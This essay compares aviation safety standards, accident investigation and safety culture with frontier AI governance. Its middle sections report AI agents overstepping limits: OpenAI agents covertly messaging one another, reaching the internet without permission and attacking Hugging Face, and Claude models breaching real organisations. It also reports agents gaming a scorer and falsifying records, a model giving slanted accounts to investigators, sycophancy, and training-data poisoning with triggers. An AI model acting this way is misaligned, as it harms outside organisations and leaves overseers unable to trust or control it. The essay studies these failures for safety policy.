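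A reconstruction like this exposes testable premises. For example, an objective may require evidence that the source code complies with the detailed requirements, and a developer may offer code review records. The records support the claim only if reviewers notice most departures from the requirements. German reported that independent code walkthroughs found about 60% of the anomalies analysts found in aircraft software. That suggests reviews are valuable, but nobody knows how many other anomalies went undetected.

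Holloway and Graydon showed that the reasoning behind DO-178C can be stated coherently, but not that its premises are true. Their work still gives the standard an advantage over a bare list of good practices, because a critic can identify which premise fails for a new technology. For a neural network, the first premise to fail is that reviewers can compare the finished program with detailed requirements.

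Process standards may also help in ways largely unrelated to this argument. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard might teach developers good practice, keep incompetent companies out, or give certifiers leverage to demand a safer design. The rejected C-130J program is an example of the last two.

### What a standard for frontier training would control

A process standard for frontier AI would have to cover the decisions that shape a model during training. The table lists the most likely controls, with a rating of the evidence that each leads to safer behaviour.

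| Control | What the records would show | Has anyone shown a link to safe behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Where the training data came from and what the developer removed | Partly, in experiments on particular kinds of data |
| Training records | Settings, rewards and intermediate versions of the model | No, but they help to explain a failure afterwards |
| Change control | Which version the developer tested, released and altered | No, but test results mean little without it |
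| Evaluation before each scale-up | Dangerous abilities found before training continues with more computing power | Partly: tests find some abilities but can't rule out others |
| Security | Who can reach the weights, and how the developer protects them | No effect on behaviour, though it keeps thieves from removing safeguards |
| Independent review | Who checked the work and what they challenged | Partly: outsiders have found problems that developers then fixed |

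The experimental evidence is strongest for training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted extensive later attempts to teach them the material, though they could still use it if someone put it in the prompt. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish when they saw a trigger phrase. Both experiments show that the contents of training data can matter a great deal, but they used models far smaller than the leading ones. A record of where data came from also helps only if someone knows what to look for in it.

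A failed update to ChatGPT shows what several of these controls can and can't do. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, then began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, reports that the automated evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

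Training records helped OpenAI find a likely cause, and keeping the earlier version let it reverse the change. The evaluation before release didn't help because nobody had defined this failure as a reason to stop the update. An auditor who checked only that the company had run its planned tests would have approved it.

Change control could go further by borrowing from DO-330, a companion to DO-178C that covers the software tools developers use to build or check aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes its rules for reusing a qualified tool. If nothing has changed, the qualification stands. If the tool's surroundings have changed, the developer must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the developer must work out which parts of the qualification still apply and redo the rest. A similar rule would suit evaluations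 of AI models, whose results could otherwise stay in use after the developer had retrained the model or given it new tools. Equivalence would be hard to judge, because a small amount of training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it.

### The process rules that already exist

The most detailed official text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Until the EU has harmonised standards, developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the Code, so the Code's status is a little like DO-178C's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

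A signatory must write a safety and security framework and apply it throughout the model's life. It must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also define tiers of risk, evaluate the model at set points during development, protect the weights, and report serious incidents. Before release, it gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

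This covers most of the controls in the table, and in the report a developer must connect its evidence to a decision. The main weakness is that the developer, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, proposes its own tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could follow the Code carefully and accept quite different risks.

Developers' own safety frameworks came first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. These policies sensibly require more protection as the danger rises, much as design assurance levels (DALs) do. But a DAL specifies the evidence in detail, whereas a framework often leaves the company to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

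ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to organisations rather than models. A company that adopts it must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit its own work and correct the problems it finds. The company can leave out controls on the standard's list if it justifies doing so. Accredited private bodies issue certificates, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one. A certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for keeping records and following up problems. But the standard sets no limits on what a model may do and no minimum test results, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

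### Whether developers keep their promises

Outsiders can assess whether companies keep their commitments only from what the companies disclose. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was about half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe publicly, so the low scores are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

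The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that might surpass human abilities. The grades combine policies, disclosures and test results with the experts' judgement. The index has the same problem as the standards, because nobody has shown that a higher grade predicts fewer incidents.

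Some lapses are easy to detect. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. The company could detect this because the policy set a deadline. It is more important, but much harder, to judge whether the evaluations were good enough.

A company can also change the rule. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

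There is a reasonable argument for this, since a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic's new version also introduced regular risk reports, which could give outsiders more to examine. But the pledge would have been the most burdensome part of the policy for the company, and Anthropic dropped it before anyone outside could enforce it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that falls behind a rival can't delete an objective from DO-178C.

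### The case for writing process rules now

The best argument for process rules is that an auditor can check compliance with them today. Nobody can measure whether a model will cause a catastrophe once in a million uses, but an auditor can establish whether the released model is the one the developer tested, who could copy its weights, and whether a manager overruled a tester's objection. These facts can justify refusing to approve a model, even if they can't prove that an approved one is safe.

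Records also preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear. After a serious incident, investigators, and perhaps courts, will want to know which data and rewards shaped the model and what its developer knew. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight in the United States, because judges ask what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by operating it without a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. A developer that ignored an established safety practice might similarly struggle to defend itself by showing that its rivals ignored it too.

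The case against process rules is that they may certify effort rather than safety. A company can hire people to produce flawless records of tests that miss the main danger, and those records may make managers and officials overconfident. Kierans and colleagues themselves warn of this, citing research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster, in which "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts continued despite formal compliance. Expensive paperwork could also keep out small developers while doing little to change how large ones train their models.

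Zietsman's proposal illustrates the danger. He accepts that DO-178C's traceability breaks down for AI systems and suggests applying it to the documents that govern them, such as an agent's written instructions. Reviewers could check whether those instructions define success and specify when they expire, and 37% of such documents fall short of his framework's standard. But a model can disobey complete instructions, so an authority would learn from the check how diligent whoever wrote the instructions was, but very little about the agent.

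This objection is strongest against rules that treat compliance as proof of safety. It is much weaker against rules about specific facts, such as which model was tested or how secure its weights are, because the record itself contains what the authority needs to know. For other rules, an authority could ask developers to keep their training and evaluation records in a common format, then match those records with later incidents to find out which practices go with fewer failures. Aviation still can't make that comparison in public after more than thirty years of DO-178B and its successor.

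## Reading the accident and service record

An authority can match a developer's records with later incidents only if someone has established what happened in each incident. In aviation, investigators who neither built nor approved the aircraft do this work.

### From a crash to a new requirement

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents. It is independent of the FAA, whose own decisions may have contributed to a crash. An investigation can lead to new requirements in four steps.

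1. Investigators collect the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records. The manufacturer and the airline send specialists to help, but the board alone decides the probable cause.
2. The board publishes its evidence, the probable cause and its recommendations. Courts can't admit the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate.
3. If other aircraft may have the same fault, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive ordering their operators to correct it. It often does this long before the investigation ends.
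4. If the existing rules missed the hazard, the FAA or Congress can change them.

The third step can be very fast. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data, and EASA and the FAA ordered a fix about a month after the incident. Airbus said on 1 December that only about 100 aircraft still needed the software change (Learmount, 2025, *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics*).

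The fourth step is slower, because the NTSB can only recommend changes. After an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board made 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations (NTSB, 2026). A year later, Congress was still debating which recommendations to make compulsory. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, warned that parts of a Senate bill would also need FAA rulemaking, and that the risk would remain until then (Roll Call, *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*, 2026).

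Some lessons concern people rather than equipment. In 1978, an airliner ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, Oregon, killing ten people, after the crew failed to communicate how little fuel was left. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* credits that crash with inspiring crew resource management, the training in communication and teamwork that airline crews now receive.

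### Reports of near misses

Most dangerous mistakes don't end in a crash, so investigators learn of them only if someone reports them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

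The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA reports of what went wrong. Analysts remove identifying details, add the reports to a public database and alert the FAA or the manufacturer to urgent hazards. The FAA normally won't penalise someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

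The criminologist John Braithwaite thinks aviation regulators may be comparatively effective partly because they tend to reward people who admit errors and severely punish cover-ups. But voluntary reports can't show how often a mistake happens, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

### The Hugging Face investigations

The AI industry had its own serious incident to learn from in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The trouble began in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed, and the agents set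 up a new message board.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI's investigation found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents tried increasingly risky approaches to apparently impossible tasks instead of giving up. OpenAI already used automated monitoring elsewhere but had not applied it to this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or evaluations. If staff can't dismiss a severe alert as a false alarm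 within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

Outsiders also investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. It could also remove any non-public information from the report.

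The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR caught that model making errors and giving overly charitable accounts of what other agents had done, and could not rule out deliberate deception. The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the examples METR found were small and obvious, but crash investigators don't face this risk because aircraft don't falsify their own flight data.

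The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that a primary driver was the search for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This may be a difference of emphasis, since OpenAI also describes the agents' focus on the scorer. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not deter an agent that was looking for information about the scorer.

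METR disclosed that it took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. METR publicly reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about the motive, so the comment is too dismissive, but it is right about the power relationship, because OpenAI could have refused access altogether.

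### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

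Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims and behaviour match what people intend). The models had good reason to believe they were in a simulation. Yet in all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised that its target was real, and this never led it to stop. A newer internal model did stop when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents can't show that newer models behave better.

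The table compares these cases with the two from aviation.

| Case | Independent access | Agreed cause | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 pitch-down, 2025 | Yes, by law | Enough agreement to order a fix | Yes, in about a month |
| Washington collision, 2025 | Yes, by law | The NTSB published its findings | Recommendations first, then bills in Congress |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Limited, with OpenAI's consent | Partly | Changes at OpenAI, bills in Congress |
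| Anthropic breaches, 2026 | Anthropic planned a METR review | Only the company's account at first | Changes at Anthropic |

Access has since improved at Anthropic. In October it gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings on incidents without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions, though these may still allow Anthropic to withhold a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November as a separate project from the breach investigation, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

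METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. They note that no agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. An NTSB for AI would fill that gap, although it would need the kind of technical staff CAISSI has struggled to keep.

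### Duties to report an incident

Investigators can't examine incidents they don't know about. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was not required to report the Hugging Face attack. The law covers incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *Trust but Verify* argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

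In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

It's unclear whether this duty would have covered the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the AI Act's exemption for pre-market testing might apply to them. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

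Congress is considering a wider duty to report incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for reports from developers and the public. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections in the broader bill it came from, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a problem. Aviation's near-miss system works because its designers first dealt with people's fear of reporting.

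Public databases can't make up for missing reports. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of events that the public knew about only because Anthropic had disclosed them. The Federation of American Scientists considers the main AI incident databases better suited to public accountability than to government use, because their scope and reliability are limited. METR has had some success with anonymity, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies shared without being named.

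### John Downer and the aviation paradox

The service record provides evidence from millions of uneventful flights as well as from accidents and near misses. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, who studies risk and regulation at the University of Bristol, attributes much of what engineers know about airliners to those uneventful flights. He argues that tests and models always simplify the world, so engineers have to judge which simplifications matter, and some of those judgements will be wrong in ways that nobody can detect beforehand. It should therefore be impossible to design a complex machine that almost never fails, yet airliners come very close. Downer calls this the aviation paradox, which is also the title of his 2017 article.

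Bird strikes illustrate the problem. Engine makers fire dead birds into running engines to show that the engines can cope, so somebody has to choose the birds' weight, number and speed. In 2009, Canada geese disabled both engines of an A320, which came down in the Hudson River. The geese were about twice as heavy as the largest bird used to certify the engines.

Downer answers the paradox by arguing that the industry learned from service what its tests could not show. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so hours flown by an older aircraft are evidence about its successor. When a fault appears, they can correct it across the fleet and keep the correction in later designs. After decades of slow change and correction, few serious surprises remain.

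Technologies such as nuclear reactors cannot accumulate comparable experience, because there are too few reactors of each design and nobody can accept the failures that would provide it. An assessor may calculate that a reactor is as reliable as an airliner, but Downer thinks that number deserves much less trust without a similar service record. Even Concorde had too little service experience. It flew for 24 years without killing a passenger, but its small fleet had made so few flights that a single crash in 2000 gave it one of the worst records of any airliner.

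An obvious objection is that flying continued to get safer while manufacturers replaced mechanical controls with computers and aluminium with composite materials. The chapter on design stability in *Rational Accidents* discusses composites and Concorde. But manufacturers introduced many design changes gradually, and some of the more abrupt ones, such as the 787's batteries and the 737 MAX's MCAS, went badly.

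The effect of design stability is harder to separate from that of other improvements, including those in pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control. Downer explains how engineers could know that airliners are reliable, but he doesn't measure how much each change contributed. Experience can also be lost. In January 2024, a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer called the failure ominous because such simple manufacturing or maintenance errors had become so rare.

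### A billion hours in seven weeks

Frontier AI differs from both reactors and airliners because it accumulates experience very quickly but has little design stability. Suppose a million copies of a model run continuously for seven weeks. Their combined exposure is:

1,000,000 × 7 weeks × 7 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.2 billion instance-hours

The 22,000 jets in service in 2014 would need about 18 years to match that if each flew 3,000 hours a year. A fault that appears once in 100,000 hours would show up about 12,000 times in the seven weeks, so a developer could find and correct ordinary faults far faster than an aircraft manufacturer can.

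If nobody saw a dangerous failure in that time, the formula for failure-free testing would put the rate at no more than about 2.6 per billion hours, with 95% confidence. This is close to the aviation target, but the formula assumes that each hour is an independent trial. A million copies of one model share every fault and run during the same seven weeks, so a fault triggered by an event in the eighth week could affect them all at once.

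A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. If n copies have an average correlation of r between their failures, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.001, a million copies count as about 1,000 independent ones. The exposure shrinks to 1.2 million hours, which supports a limit of roughly one failure in 400,000 hours. Adding more copies would hardly help. The correlation here is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. It may not be small, because in the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did once they could communicate.

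Rare catastrophes are a problem even if the copies are independent. Suppose the model causes an average of one catastrophe per ten billion hours. It would have an 89% chance of running for seven weeks without one, but a 58% chance of causing at least one in a full year. The developer could therefore have an excellent record after seven weeks and still be more likely than not to cause a catastrophe within a year.

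The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Anthropic's models had breached real organisations months before anyone found out, and the company discovered the breaches only because another developer's incident prompted it to look.

Finally, the developer may replace the model just as the evidence becomes useful. Anthropic completed training runs for three internal models between July and October 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A new model may share much of its predecessor's training data and methods, but nobody has shown how much of the old safety record carries over.

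Optimists can reply that AI developers, unlike crash investigators, can recreate an incident many times. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It can give the same test to every later model. Lessons about monitoring and isolation also still apply when the model changes. But such tests cover only failures that have already happened, and a new model may recognise that it is being tested.

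### Accidents too large to learn from

All of this learning depends on surviving the accident. An air crash can kill hundreds of people, but the industry can still investigate it and correct the rest of the fleet. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, there might be no chance to do the same. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

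The usual reply is that smaller failures give warning of larger ones. The July attack gives some support for this, since OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised communication and internet access for weeks beforehand. A duty to report near misses during evaluations would have given an authority a chance to act on that evidence. But the people responsible for acting on such warnings have to recognise them in time, and OpenAI's own staff did not.

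Small incidents are also informative only about catastrophes that share their causes. An agent that cheats on an impossible task may reveal a good deal about how a more capable agent could escape its developer's control, but it reveals much less about whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Such help might go unnoticed until people fell ill, so an authority would have to write its requirements before the accident. The aviation industry did this with DO-178, but it had half a century of aircraft investigations from which to learn what to worry about.

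## Comparing the working cultures of safety engineers and AI researchers

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who could have stopped the evaluations did not understand those signs. An organisation's working culture partly determines whether a warning reaches the right person and what that person does about it. The nuclear industry developed the idea of a "safety culture", and the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses it by visiting nuclear sites and reviewing their documents and procedures, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

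Attitudes are hard to inspect, so it is more useful to compare what people do.

| Practice | Certified aviation and functional safety | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | An authority can refuse an aircraft; an independent assessor can withhold approval of a safety function | The company's own leaders usually decide |
| Burden of proof | The maker must show that the product complies | Often on whoever wants a delay, though safety frameworks call for some evidence |
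| Dissent | An examiner can refuse to sign, and US manufacturers must investigate reports of interference | Internal channels vary; California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks |
| Promotion | Finishing approved products, often against a deadline | Publications, more capable models and product launches |
| Qualifications | Employers must be able to show that people are competent for their safety roles | No required training in safety |

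Safety engineers begin with hazards because changing a design is cheaper before anyone has built it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contrasts this with safety cases for frontier AI, which tend to rely on tests of the finished model. Machine learning researchers learned to compete on benchmarks (shared tests that give each model a score) and to publish quickly so others could build on their results. This made it easy to compare models and find mistakes. It also makes AI researchers more open in some ways than avionics companies, which rarely publish data on their defects. But researchers raise a benchmark score by improving a model's average performance, while a safety engineer may care most about one rare failure.

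Safety engineers and AI researchers differ less in the qualifications they need than in the authority of their sign-off. Functional safety engineers can earn certificates from bodies such as exida and TÜV Rheinland, which require relevant experience and an exam. IEC 61508 doesn't require any particular certificate, but its 2010 edition requires companies to ensure and document the competence of people with safety responsibilities. Most American aerospace engineers don't need a state engineering licence either, because most states exempt manufacturers' employees. However, a designated engineering representative's signature counts as FAA approval of technical data, while no AI researcher's signature has a similar effect on a model's release.

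### When safety engineers are overruled

These practices can fail under pressure. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that schedule pressure also reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe.

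Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way, as each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve. Their paper contains no new data on AI companies, and they acknowledge that their three historical cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. All three ended in disaster, so the comparison leaves out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves.

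Boeing shows that a company can have formal safety practices without its employees trusting them. In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA convened at Congress's direction reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. The panel drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit that makes findings for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But the panel found that, more than three years after Congress had strengthened the law, managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

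Appointing an official critic is not enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the group knew the dissent was insincere. It argues that an objection is more likely to change the outcome if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Silicon Valley Bank had no such agreement. Its risk department found that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bonds, then changed the assumptions in its model. Losses on those bonds helped set off the run that destroyed the bank about two and a half years later.

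People who take their concerns outside the organisation often suffer for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing had harmed careers in 43% to 57% of the cases it examined across several industries. Only 13% of the whistleblowers had reported anonymously. Well-documented cases may be worse than average, since a complaint that a manager quietly resolves leaves little for researchers to study.

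### What AI practitioners told interviewers

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers. Most came from large multinational companies. The paper does not name the companies, so readers can't tell how many interviewees worked for frontier developers. The interviews also predate ChatGPT's release.

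Participants from four of the six companies described formal ethics review teams or programmes. But some reviews were optional, and the people who assessed a system could not always act on what they found. Companies rewarded research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching products, so both could see a risk assessment as a delay. One ethics analyst said it was hard to get product teams to reduce risks because "they just want to launch the product".

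The interviewers then introduced two methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways that each part or step could fail. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the scores:

risk priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

The result needs careful handling because a deadly but very unlikely failure could score 10 × 1 × 6 = 60, the same as a nuisance rated 2 × 6 × 5. Aviation avoids this problem by setting the permitted frequency of a failure according to its severity.

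With the other method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers can find dangers that arise even when no part has failed. They first decide which losses to prevent, then map how people and machines control one another. For each control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. On a frontier training run, for example, they might ask what would happen if staff received an alert only after the agents had reached the internet.

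Participants liked the structure of both methods, but one product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several asked how the methods could work for a language model with no defined application. These were first impressions from people who were not experts in safety engineering. The interviewers spent about five minutes explaining each method and about ten discussing it.

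For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight for 30 minutes each. Four participants worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering. The paper identifies none of them as working for a frontier developer. Participants reported that formal hazard analysis was mainly a practice of regulated industries, and that fear of being found culpable had discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards. But one participant had worked for a company that paid employees a bonus for reporting a possible failure that later happened. The sample is tiny, though the low response may reflect how sensitive the subject is. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they had approval to answer.

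For a more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked for frontier AI companies and four had previously worked for one. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One frontier researcher was impressed that leaders raised such worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics were more likely to describe the subject as professionally risky, and one said that people who raised it could be dismissed as crackpots.

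These interviews are good evidence that frontier researchers know about the dangers and are allowed to discuss them. But the sample was not random, and people who agree to an interview about risk may be unusually interested in it. The interviews were also about automated research rather than release decisions, so they don't show whether a worried researcher could stop a release.

Surveys reach more people but have a similar gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Most authors in those venues don't work for frontier developers, and the question measures what respondents want rather than what their employers do.

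Company documents aren't good evidence of working culture either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia 75% for having a strong risk culture, citing statements in its framework about building risk awareness into daily work. Boeing could probably have produced similar statements despite its safety failures.

### Two theories of accidents

Sociologists have long disagreed about how much a good culture can do to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents even if competent people run them, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and events follow one another too quickly for people to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings left the operators with a false picture of the reactor. Extra safeguards can add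 to the problem because they add parts that can interact. Perrow preferred to simplify or slow down such systems, and to abandon the most dangerous ones.

High reliability theory is more optimistic. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, even the most junior person on the flight deck who sees a danger can stop flight operations. Kroll and colleagues write that such organisations investigate small irregularities, value maintenance and give people overlapping duties so that they can check one another. These organisations also investigate mistakes to improve the system instead of mainly looking for someone to blame.

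Perrow's theory predicts that AI companies will keep having accidents if they run many fast, interacting agents, however conscientious the staff are. The best precautions would be to run fewer agents together, isolate them and make them wait for approval. High reliability theory predicts that a company could keep serious accidents rare if it investigated every odd result and let junior staff halt a training run. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies similar principles to research, with required documentation, adversarial testing and several layers of checks. Perrow would probably worry about how those layers might interact.

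The Hugging Face attack fits both theories. The agents found a way to communicate that nobody had intended, and staff failed to act on an early warning. A single accident can't settle the dispute, because supporters of high reliability theory can always say the organisation was not reliable enough. A long safe period can't settle it either, because Perrow's supporters can attribute it to luck.

High reliability theory is also harder to apply to AI development than its practices are to copy. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times with familiar equipment, so it learns what normal operation looks like. AI developers replace their models every few months, and unexpected behavior in a new model may be a new ability or the start of an accident. A developer could give its staff the crew's right to stop work immediately, but they would lack the experience to know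 when to use it.

### How AI companies behaved in 2026

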